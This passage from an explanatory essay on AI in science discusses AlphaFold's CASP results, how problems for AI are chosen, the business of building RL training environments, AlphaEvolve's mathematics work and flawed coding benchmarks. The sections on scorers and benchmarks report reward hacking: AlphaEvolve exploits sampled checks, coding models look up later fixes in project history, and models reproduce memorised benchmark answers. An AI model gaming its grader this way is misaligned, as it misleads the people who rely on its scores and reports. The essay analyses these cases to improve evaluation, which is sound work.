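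The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as the percentage of backbone atoms (one per amino acid) within a set distance of their measured positions, averaged over limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å. A prediction with 60 per cent of these atoms within 1 Å, 80 within 2, 96 within 4 and all within 8 would score 84. Scores above 50 usually mean the overall fold is right. The organisers regard scores above about 90 as competitive with experiment, since measurements contain errors too.

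*Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median score of 92.4 for AlphaFold 2. Counting the best of its five permitted attempts, it scored above 90 on 58 of 92 protein domains (sections that fold as units) and above 70 on 87. Its median backbone error was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the second-best entries scored below 60. The assessors knew the entrants only by number. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, the assessor Nick Grishin said that group 427, which was AlphaFold 2, was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow".

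The team did intervene in a few entries. The transport protein mentioned above can open towards the inside or the outside of the cell, but AlphaFold's first five predictions all showed the same state. The team removed most of the alignment and supplied selected templates until the network also produced the other state. For an enzyme of 2,180 amino acids, the program failed on parts of the full chain, so they predicted sections separately and used the results as templates for the whole. After they retrained the network on longer pieces, it matched this result without help.

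AlphaFold 2 was also accurate on proteins outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on structures released after its training data ended. On 3,144 chains without a close relative in the training data, its median backbone error was 1.46 Å. This is strong evidence that it generalises to new proteins, though the task was still structure prediction.

### Fifty years of preparation

The measured structures AlphaFold trained on came from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that opened in 1971. *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* reports that more than 60,000 structural biologists had contributed to it by 2022. They obtained most of the structures by firing X-rays through protein crystals or by imaging frozen samples with electrons. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* cites an estimate that repeating all the measurements would cost about $19 billion.

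Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold on structures released by 30 April 2018. They put the number of unique proteins with known structures at around 100,000. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, gives a figure of about 150,000 known structures. The archive contains many near-duplicates, so it holds more structures than distinct proteins.

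CASP gave researchers a common score and a record of which ideas worked. Researchers proposed using co-evolution to find contacts in 1994. For 14 years after 2000, the accuracy of the most confident long-range contact predictions stayed at around 20 per cent. Better statistics raised it to nearly 50 per cent in 2016, and neural networks raised it to about 70 per cent in 2018. Kryshtafovych and colleagues credit AlphaFold 2 with new ideas of DeepMind's own, but they write that the company's 2018 entry built directly on methods from the CASP community.

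Because the data were public, outsiders could train their own copy of AlphaFold 2, as *OpenProteinSet* describes. On 90 domains from the next CASP, the copy averaged 73.8 and the original 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The copy wasn't fully independent, since it learned partly from structures that the original had predicted.

The contest also supplied experimental checks on AlphaFold's predictions, which AlphaFold cannot provide for itself. Confirming a predicted structure takes a laboratory, whereas a solution in TensorGame can be checked quickly and exactly. An exercise early in the pandemic showed how hard it is to judge predictions without experiments. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the CASP community pooled predictions for ten coronavirus proteins of unknown structure and used a range of methods to estimate which predictions were most accurate. When laboratories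 later solved two of the structures, AlphaFold's predictions were by far the most accurate, but only one method had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and for only one protein. AlphaFold's estimates of its own accuracy have been much more useful, although they are also predictions.

### What a single structure leaves out

AlphaFold 2 learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB for a given sequence. Many proteins have more than one shape, and some have no stable shape. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that for one CASP14 target, T1027, which moves a great deal in solution, AlphaFold's model fitted the laboratory data less well than the experimental structure did. For two other targets in the comparison, AlphaFold's models fitted the data at least as well as the experimental structures.

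Fold-switching proteins, which rebuild part of their structure in response to a signal, are a harder test. AlphaFold 2 has sometimes predicted both forms, but both may have been in its training data. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* compared its set of fold switchers with the training data of an open-source copy of AlphaFold 2 and found all of them there. Bryant and Noé retrained the network without the alternative shapes. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that their version, CFold, predicted 57 per cent of those shapes correctly, mostly where the change was small or moderate. CFold consistently failed on fold switchers whose second form was missing from its training data.

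AlphaFold still does more than memorise. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) retrained the network on deliberately reduced data, and it generalised well even when nearly all examples of one type of local structure were missing. AlphaFold predicts one good structure for an unfamiliar protein much more reliably than it predicts a second structure for the same protein.

AlphaFold's task was also to predict each chain largely in isolation. A subunit of the bacterial flagellum, the whip-like tail that some bacteria swim with, was among the worst results in CASP14 because its neighbours in a 52-part assembly determine much of its shape, and entrants had received no details of that assembly. Missing partners did not always cause errors. AlphaFold predicted the shape of binding sites for zinc and haem correctly although neither was in the input, presumably because proteins with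 similar sequences in the PDB usually hold them.

Some biologists objected that AlphaFold had not solved protein folding, since it doesn't show how a chain gets from its loose state to its final one. The 192 intermediate structures are steps in the network's calculation, not stages in a real molecule's folding. Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied that the supposed need for a special pathway rests on a mistaken argument from 1968 that a protein has too many possible shapes to find the right one by searching. A protein's energy falls as it folds, which guides it to the right shape, and biochemists have designed many working proteins without designing a pathway. The reply supports calling structure prediction solved for single, ordered proteins, but it doesn't explain the physical process.

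A second objection was that AlphaFold depends on the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins, which play no part in how a protein physically folds. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. Even so, some predictions from a single sequence were highly accurate.

AlphaFold omits other information because its output is a set of coordinates. Given a sequence with one altered amino acid, it returns another set of coordinates but does not estimate whether the altered protein is less stable or causes disease. The coordinates also do not show when a cell makes the protein, how much it makes, or what happens when a drug blocks it.

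### What later systems have recovered

Soon after AlphaFold 2's release, researchers found that simple changes to the input let it predict how proteins fit together, and training it on protein complexes improved the results. This is some evidence that what it learned transfers, but only to a closely related task.

AlphaFold 3 covers far more of the missing binding partners. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicts complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, including drugs. Its final stage is a diffusion model. During training, the program adds random noise to the true atomic positions and the network learns to recover them. To make a prediction, the model starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step.

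In a test on 428 complexes of proteins with small molecules, AlphaFold 3 did much better than standard docking programs, which search for ways to fit a molecule into a protein. It did so even though those programs used information from the measured complex. AlphaFold 3 also improved on earlier methods for antibodies, although its best results there came from ranking the output of 1,000 runs. On RNA it fell short of the best CASP entry that had expert human help.

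AlphaFold 3 leaves most of the problem of protein motion unsolved. Running it repeatedly does not reproduce the range of shapes that a protein takes in solution. Cereblon, a protein that some cancer drugs bind to, is open when empty and closed when occupied, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases. The diffusion stage also introduced a new fault, as it can produce orderly structure in regions that have none. Training on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, which represents such regions as loose ribbons, reduced this fault. In the test on small molecules, 4.4 per cent of predictions had the wrong handedness somewhere in the structure.

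By 2024 the CASP organisers were handling alternative conformations, RNA and protein–ligand complexes (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025, *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*). In 2026 Hassabis still described AlphaFold 2's output as a "static snapshot" and a simulated cell as a future goal. He suggested modelling a single biochemical pathway next, and then perhaps a yeast cell (Hassabis and Manyika).

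### Effects on research and drug discovery

The clearest measured benefit is in solving structures. X-ray data from a crystal lack some of the information needed to reconstruct a molecule, and a good initial model can supply it. CASP14 models enabled laboratories to solve three difficult crystal structures, and another model helped correct an error in a measured one. A later study tested whether models could have made it possible to solve other CASP14 structures, and found only two targets for which they were not good enough. Researchers can also check a model against the X-ray data, because a wrong model will not fit them.

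*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that, after decades of work, experimentally determined structures covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins. The public AlphaFold database began in 2021 with about 300,000 predicted structures and now has more than 214 million, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*. These figures measure how many structures are available, but not how many experiments the predictions have shortened or how many would have succeeded without them.

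The evidence on drugs is more indirect. Predicting where a molecule binds can help chemists choose what to make, and AlphaFold 3 improved these predictions for small molecules. But a medicine must also reach the right tissue, have the intended effect and be safe, and a benchmark of atomic positions measures none of this. AlphaFold's output is plainly useful to structural biologists, but only results from drug programmes can show how much it has increased the number of new medicines.

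### Why are there so few AlphaFolds?

Few other specialised networks have changed a science as much as AlphaFold has. One explanation is that data at the frontier of knowledge are scarce and uninterpreted. A language model learns from text, in which people have already described causes and sorted observations into concepts. A network trained on raw measurements has to find the pattern itself, often from few examples. Experts must therefore build in what they know, as AlphaFold's designers did with alignments, pairs and triangles. Few teams know both the science and neural network design well enough to do this.

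A small experiment from 2026 tested how much built-in knowledge matters when training data are unlimited. Five networks had to predict the motion of three bodies under gravity, which a simulator can generate endlessly from a simple law. Each network had about 37,000 adjustable numbers and trained on 20 million samples from 10-second trajectories. One was a transformer, the general design behind language models. Another, a graph network, explicitly represented the effect of each body on each other body, much as AlphaFold represents pairs of amino acids. The graph network performed much better than the others, including those with energy conservation or other physics built in.

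The experimenter then enlarged the transformer to a million adjustable numbers, about 13 times as many as the graph network had, and gave it three times as much data. The specialised graph network was still more accurate for roughly the first 10 seconds, the length of the training trajectories. Over the full 30 seconds of the test, however, the more general transformer had the lower error in both position and energy.

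The comparison was somewhat uneven because the transformer received eight past positions while the graph network received only the current one, and nobody trained a graph network of the transformer's size. Neither network had learned the law of gravity, and more data did not ensure that either would. For a system like the Sun, Earth and Moon, the graph network predicted that the Earth would move towards the Sun. The transformer kept the Earth's orbit more stable but moved the bodies out of their shared plane, although no force acted in that direction. The experiment therefore supports a weaker version of the explanation, in which built-in knowledge reduces the data and computing power needed, but a larger general network can sometimes do without it.

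Protein prediction has moved in the same direction. In AlphaFold 3, Abramson and colleagues simplified the treatment of alignments and dropped much of the built-in geometry. *SimpleFold* (2025) went further, using only standard transformer blocks. With 3 billion parameters, it came close to the best specialised systems on standard benchmarks. It also did well at predicting several shapes for one protein, though a good score for a whole protein can hide a mistake in the region that changes shape.

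But SimpleFold learned from about 9 million structures predicted by earlier models, as well as from measurements in the PDB. AlphaFold 3 also trained partly on earlier predictions. Expert knowledge had helped produce the training data for these more general networks, so their success does not show that a general network could have come first. The scarcity argument is strongest for the first successful system in a field, and weaker once that system can generate examples for its successors.

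Scarce data also make progress hard to judge. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that there are too few experimental results on disordered proteins, which lack a fixed shape, to assess predictions about them. Until laboratories produce more, nobody can run a contest like CASP14 for those proteins.

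## How do people choose the problems that AI systems are trained on?

AlphaTensor and AlphaFold both worked on problems that people had chosen partly because the available methods suited them. Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, his Nobel lecture, listed three features of a suitable problem:

1. The possible answers form a huge combinatorial space. They are combinations of many parts, and there are far too many to try one by one.
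2. There is a clear objective, a number to raise or lower.
3. There is plenty of data or an accurate, efficient simulator, and ideally both.

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions and a typical protein has an estimated 10³⁰⁰ conceivable shapes, too many for any computer to check. A neural network learns from the data or the simulator which answers are plausible, so a search needs to cover only a small part of the space. The objective guides that search. Noughts and crosses has a clear objective and an exact simulator, but it doesn't need a neural network because a computer can play out every possible game.

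| Problem | Huge space of answers? | Clear objective? | Data or simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes: win the game | Yes: the rules are an exact simulator |
| Protein structure | Yes | Yes: match the measured structure | Yes for ordered proteins, but too little data on disordered ones |
| Matrix multiplication | Yes: about 280 trillion possible moves on AlphaTensor's 4×4 board modulo 2 | Yes: use fewer products | Yes: arithmetic is an exact simulator |
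| Weather | Yes, though it varies continuously and isn't a combination of separate parts | Yes: reduce the forecast's error | Yes: decades of measurements, and physical simulators |
| Clinical treatment decision | Sometimes: few options for one prescription, many for a long course of treatment | Partly: longer life, fewer side effects and the patient's own priorities can conflict | Partly: many records, but they show only the treatment each patient received |
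| Social policy | Yes: taxes, benefits and rules combine in countless ways | No: people disagree about what the policy should achieve | Mostly no: few comparable cases, and simulators that rest on disputed assumptions |

The examples of Go, proteins, matrix multiplication and weather come from Hassabis's lecture. Choosing a patient's treatment fits the criteria less well because both its objective and its data have problems. Suppose hospital records show that patients on the stronger of two drugs died more often. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may have given it to the sickest patients, and the records don't show how the same patients would have done on the other drug. Narrower medical tasks fit much better. In one example, also from the lecture, a system identifies eye disease from retinal scans. It only has to name the disease, and a specialist can check the answer.

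In social policy, the main problem is that people disagree about goals, which more data would not resolve. Even if economists could predict exactly how a higher minimum wage would affect earnings and employment, voters would still disagree about how many lost jobs would be too many. A designer could train a system to minimise unemployment, but choosing that measure would settle much of the political question before training began.

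People can sometimes make a problem meet the criteria by restating it. Hassabis and Manyika discuss whether a problem can be "described as or converted into" a search through a combinatorial space. Matrix multiplication needed this conversion before AlphaTensor could play it as a game. Hassabis's example of an objective in nature is free energy, which a folding protein tends to minimise. AlphaFold's designers used a more convenient objective, closeness to measured structures, so the network never had to calculate a protein's free energy.

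### Root node problems

The three criteria concern whether AI can solve a problem, but a solvable problem may be trivial. Hassabis therefore also looks for what he calls root node problems. He pictures knowledge as a tree, where solving a problem near the root opens new branches of research. Protein structure is his main example, because so much of biology and drug discovery depends on it. He puts fusion energy, weather, materials design and fundamental mathematics in the same group.

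Root node problems, whose solutions open new branches of science, are easier to recognise after someone has solved them. Protein structure was a fairly safe choice because biologists had long wanted to predict it, and experimental groups were ready to use the answers. There is no such evidence for a problem that nobody yet considers important. Work on Go did not open a new branch of science by itself, but its methods led to AlphaZero and then AlphaTensor. A problem can therefore be worth choosing for what researchers learn while solving it.

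### What success on a chosen problem shows

Suppose a laboratory considers 1,000 scientific problems, picks the 20 that best fit its methods and solves 18 of them. Its 90 per cent success rate applies only to problems that passed the screening. The laboratory hasn't tried the other 980, and it should expect to solve a smaller share of them because they fit its methods less well. This is a selection effect, a misleading pattern that comes from how someone chose the cases.

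The CASP organisers chose the proteins for the 2020 contest, so AlphaFold's scores are good evidence of how well it does on single, ordered proteins in general. But DeepMind chose protein structure out of all the problems in biology, so the scores provide very little evidence about the problems it passed over.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) separates demonstrations from scientific studies. A demonstration shows that a system can do something impressive, while a study tests a falsifiable hypothesis about how an algorithm behaves and tries to rule out other explanations. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues consider both valuable but warn against confusing them. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI in science. Li argues that when a system finds an algorithm that passes an exact check,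 the result supports the claim that the algorithm meets the stated conditions, but does not automatically support broader claims about science.

The same selection affects tests of AI on ordinary work. In *A benchmark map of the US economy*, Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write and grade tasks for AI developers, compared 29 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with the US government's list of occupations. Only 208 of 923 occupations had a task covered by at least five benchmark questions. The benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 work tasks, about 5 per cent. They reached 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners.

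Benchmarks were more likely to cover occupations with a large total wage bill and tasks that other researchers had judged AI could affect. For example, they covered many of the tasks that lawyers do but hardly any of the tasks of legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI. Mercor calls these results provisional. It left out benchmarks that leading models already do well on and limited how many it took from each field, and any incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is. Mercor also sells benchmarks and training data, so it has a commercial interest in showing gaps. Even so, the difference between lawyers and legal secretaries would be hard to explain if benchmark designers had picked occupations at random.

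### How companies build environments for language models

Developers of language models now need thousands of training problems, far more than any one laboratory could choose with the care that DeepMind gave to protein structure. An industry has formed to supply them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research institute Epoch AI, including founders of companies that build training environments and researchers at the laboratories that use them.

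In this industry, "environment" usually means the software an agent can act on, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task is an instruction and a grader, which is the program or language model that scores the result. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, such as making a table of revenue by region. Coding environments often contain only one task, because preparing another project is fairly cheap.

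Mathematics and coding came first because their answers are easy to check. Demand has since moved towards office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and towards longer jobs that involve several programs. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes a typical order. A developer that wants its model to make better presentations pays a vendor for a copy of PowerPoint. Since there is no simple way to calculate whether a presentation is good, the vendor may also hire management consultants and designers to write a rubric for grading each set of slides. The model then makes many presentations, and training strengthens the behaviour behind those that score well.

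A coding environment can come from work that programmers have already done. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe how the creators of a collection called SWE-rebench made theirs automatically:

1. They started with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 30,000 public projects.
2. They kept changes that the project had accepted, that solved a clearly described problem and that came with tests.
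3. A language model worked out how to install each project, and a program rebuilt it as it stood before the change.
4. The program ran the tests before and after applying the human programmer's solution. It kept a task only if at least one test failed beforehand, every failing test then passed, and no working test broke.

This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in 20. Another method is to insert bugs into working code, for example by reversing a condition. It produces many more tasks, but the bugs may be less like the ones programmers make. Kourabi and Patel expect that the leading laboratories combine the two methods.

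Prices depend mostly on how closely an environment has to imitate the original and on who else may use it.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| A vendor's contract for three months | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions |
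| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price |

These figures are rough because they come from a few people in a secretive market. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by Mechanize, which builds coding environments, that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing power per training task. A faulty task that cost $200 can therefore waste 12 times its price in computing power.

### Checking difficulty and quality

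A task also has to be the right difficulty for the model. Suppose a model attempts a task 64 times, and each success earns a reward of 1. A common training method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two attempts succeed, the average is about 0.03, so each success is 0.97 above it and training strongly reinforces what the model did in those two. If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

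Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One person suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time. When a model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a vendor can ask a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer. A good collection also includes some tasks that are still too hard, because the model may be able to learn from them later. People therefore have to keep choosing new problems as models improve, since a set that suited last year's model may be of little use for training the next one.

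The people Barber and Denain interviewed found it hard to produce more tasks without lowering their quality. Experts were fairly easy to hire, but managing them and making sure they weren't using language models to do the work was harder. One researcher complained that many vendors use AI to put together faulty copies of websites that are useless for training.

In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor identified as Victoria describes the same pressure from a worker's side. She recalls that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while the number of people on the project tripled. This is only one account, but such conditions would give anyone a reason to write tasks hastily.

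### Who decides what is worth building?

A few AI laboratories have most of the influence over which problems are chosen, because they buy most of the environments. The Information reported that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from developers of general-purpose AI models (cited in 茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds training environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

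AI laboratories buy training environments in different ways. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic works with more than a dozen vendors and is often a new company's first customer. OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams drive the choice. Laboratories also build environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities secret.

One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". This resembles Hassabis's approach, with commercial value in place of scientific importance. Both considerations shaped a simulated online shop for computer parts, which its vendor, Surge AI, describes in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). Ritchie and colleagues chose customer support because it is economically important work that agents could take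 on with little extra effort, because its tasks range from easy to hard, and because they thought it needed skills useful in any job. People with experience of customer support wrote the tasks. In one, a customer's order triggers compatibility warnings, and the agent has to find the reason and suggest the cheapest fix.

Some buyers choose training environments by following other buyers. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese laboratories have bought the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI because they see those companies' purchases as a sign that the products work. It estimates that American data companies sell Chinese laboratories about $500 million worth of data, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that this figure covers data services broadly and that nobody has given a separate figure for environments.

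The experts who write a task decide what counts as good work within it. Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, bases medical questions on cases she has seen and corrects answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe (Gold, 2026, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*). Mercor's experts grade answers with rubrics that they write after consulting others in their field. A rubric gives a clinical task the clear objective it lacked, but it measures agreement with a group of doctors rather than whether patients recover.

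A task that people can grade may also leave out most of the job. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* profiles Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who writes tasks for Mercor in the evenings. In one task, a model has to write a fictitious pupil's social and developmental history from interview notes, school records and a medical report. In her day job, Kozak helped a family who were living in a car. She saw the children every other day and called their mother every few days until, months later, they had a stable home. She thinks this human part makes up about 70 per cent of good social work. A model could become excellent at her written tasks without practising that part of the job.

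### Sixty-seven problems for AlphaEvolve

Researchers can reduce the selection effect by trying many problems and reporting the failures too. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and two colleagues applied AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to improve programs, to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Some had known solutions, which the researchers could compare with AlphaEvolve's answers. They set out to report everything they tried, including problems on which they had spent little time.

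The system had two modes. In search mode, each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could for one case, usually by improving the best one so far. In the more difficult generaliser mode, a program had to work for cases of any size and was scored on how well it did across a range of them.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems, improved on it in several, and fell short on others. It did best when small changes to a program produced small changes in the score, which let it improve gradually. The researchers concluded that it was good at finding results that were within reach of existing mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to work out, and that it was probably the wrong tool where progress needed a deep new idea. They suggested that mathematicians could eventually use such systems to sort large numbers of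 problems into those that are "AlphaEvolve-hard", which the method struggles with, and those that are promising for further work.

The 67 problems were still a selected group. Most can be restated as finding the largest or smallest possible value of some quantity, the kind of problem AlphaEvolve was designed for. The study gives a fair picture of how often the system succeeds on such problems, but not of how it would do in the rest of mathematics.

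In one case, three AI systems carried out nearly the whole process. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small one can be. In a finite version of the problem in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a new construction that worked for infinitely many sizes. Another Google system, Deep Think, proved a formula for the number of points in it, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. In four and five dimensions, the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

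### Experts got more from the system

Georgiev and his colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when the person using it was an expert on the problem. Good advice in the prompt almost always led to much better results, because the system developed whatever idea it was given as far as it could. The researchers also got better at prompting it with practice. These conclusions come from their experience rather than a controlled trial, but one of their experiments shows how much a single fact can matter.

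The experiment concerned Nikodym sets. In a finite grid of q² points, a Nikodym set contains, for every point of the grid, all the other points on some line through that point. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. When the researchers ran it again and told it that leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and it eventually reached the full amount.

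Ignoring constant factors, q log q is about 94,000 and q^1.5 is about 1.03 million when q = 10,201. The hint specified only how good an answer AlphaEvolve should look for, not how to find it. An expert would know this target from reading earlier work, but a newcomer might not.

Each problem took up to a few hours to prepare on average, and the researchers expected an equivalent traditional approach, started from scratch, to usually take much longer. Most of these problems already had precise definitions and a natural quantity to improve. Where people have not agreed on what to measure, they have to work that out first.

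### What does a mathematician do when designing a scorer?

Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, gives a simple example. The problem is to place N circles of equal size in a square with sides of length 1 so that the circles are as large as possible. AlphaEvolve proposes the centres, and the scorer computes the largest radius that fits:

r = the smaller of (a) the shortest distance from any centre to a side and (b) half the shortest distance between two centres

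With two circles centred at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75), the nearest side is 0.25 away and half the distance between the centres is about 0.354, so the score is the smaller of the two, 0.25. Moving the centres to about (0.293, 0.293) and (0.707, 0.707) makes both quantities about 0.293, which is the highest possible score. A person had to recognise that only these two distances mattered, but did not have to tell AlphaEvolve how to arrange the circles.

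Harder problems require more decisions about scoring and test cases. Bérczi, a geometer working outside his specialism, used AlphaEvolve on three open questions in combinatorics. He treated the scorer as the mathematical definition of each problem, because changing it would change what the experiment meant. He chose the test cases in advance and included difficult ones, so that a program written by AlphaEvolve could not succeed only on typical examples. Relabelling the points of a graph does not change the mathematics, so he often scored a program on several random relabellings and counted the worst result. This kept AlphaEvolve from relying on accidental features of the labels.

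He also had to decide which conditions were absolute and which deserved partial credit. In one problem, an all-or-nothing score would have given nearly every program zero, so he gave points for each column of a grid that a program completed correctly. Georgiev and his colleagues did something similar for a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another. They used a score based on the distances between the cylinders, which worked better than counting the touching pairs because it also rewarded near misses.

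Language models helped Bérczi write the scoring code, so his main contribution was deciding what it should measure. He ran about ten short experiments on each problem instead of one long one, and used the early runs to find loopholes and improve the tests. His results were conjectures and algorithms for further study, not proofs.

### When a high score means the wrong thing

The loopholes that Bérczi looked for lead to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Georgiev and his colleagues ran into a harmless case. Some of their problems required a function that is never negative, but a computer cannot test infinitely many points, so the scorer checked only a sample. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited approximations of this kind.

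Suppose a function must never be negative, but the scorer checks it only at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes every check because it equals 1 at each of these points, yet it breaks the rule by falling to −1 halfway between them. A designer could add more points, but a higher-frequency wave would pass those checks too. The only secure solution is to prove that the function stays non-negative between the points, or to allow only functions that are certain to do so.

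Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training environment. In a coding task, a model may find the programmer's later fix in the project's history. The tests pass, but the model has practised looking up an answer instead of repairing a program. Vendors often need many attempts to close such loopholes. Models had become less likely to cheat over the previous year, but cheating was still a leading concern.

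A score can also be wrong when the system behaves as its designers hoped. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after each of 1,699 candidate problems had been independently reviewed by three software engineers.

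OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check. It covered 138 problems, 27.6 per cent of the set, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138, or 82 problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests required details that a correct solution did not need | 35.5% |
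| The tests checked for features that the description did not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests tried to load a function called get_annotation. The description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used another name failed. Another problem came from a change that fixed three bugs. The problem's description covered only one, but the tests checked all three.

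The 59.4 per cent applies only to the difficult problems that OpenAI picked out, not to all 500. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 per cent of the full set, though the other 362 problems may contain more. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent, which left little room for honest improvement.

Models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Its reasoning on one of them included the name of a required setting, memorized from a later version of the software.

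These faults matter for training as well, because developers build many training tasks from the same kind of material. The automatic check used for SWE-rebench, described above, would not catch a test that requires a specific function name, because it only confirms that the human programmer's solution passes, and that solution uses the expected name. An agent trained on such a task would lose reward for correct work that used a different name, and might learn to guess what the tests require.

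In February 2026 OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew this advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter marked 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these and a researcher made the final judgement, which gave a count of 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the 731. Software engineers, working five to a task, counted 249, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent are broken overall.

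Some of the faults made models look worse than they were, as in the earlier benchmark, but others made them look better because the tests checked too little to catch incomplete solutions. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all the tasks, while the review by AI agents put it at 4.1 per cent. The best models' success rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, so if 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed some of them.

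OpenAI traces many of the faults to where the tasks came from. Programmers had written the descriptions and tests for colleagues who could ask questions and often discussed a change at length before accepting it. The tests were meant to check only one particular solution, not every solution that might work. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. That would give each task a clearer objective but give up the ready supply of real problems that had made these benchmarks attractive.

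## Does skill learned in a simplified world carry over to real tasks?

AlphaTensor and AlphaFold produced useful answers even though neither system could do anything outside its own problem. But a company that trains an agent to handle complaints or repair software needs the agent's skill to transfer, because it plans to use the agent itself on tasks that did not appear in training. Transfer can fail because the simulator is inaccurate or, even with a perfect simulator, because the agent learns something that works only in the situations it practised.

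### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002, limits how much harm a slightly inaccurate simulator can do. It concerns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing a move in each situation, and compares the total reward that the policy can expect in the simulator with the total it can expect in the world. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the simulator gets the rewards right, the totals differ by at most

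γe / (2(1 − γ)²)

As in the maze, γ sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value, so the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. This is also roughly the number of steps ahead that matter.

The number e is the simulator's largest error in any single step. Suppose pushing a cup moves it with probability 0.9 in the simulator and 0.8995 in the world, and otherwise leaves it where it was. Each of the two outcomes is off by 0.0005, and these differences add up to e = 0.001. The simulator puts half of e, or one chance in 2,000, on the wrong outcome.

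The table shows the effect an error of this size can have. Its last column uses an exact worst-case formula from *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024).

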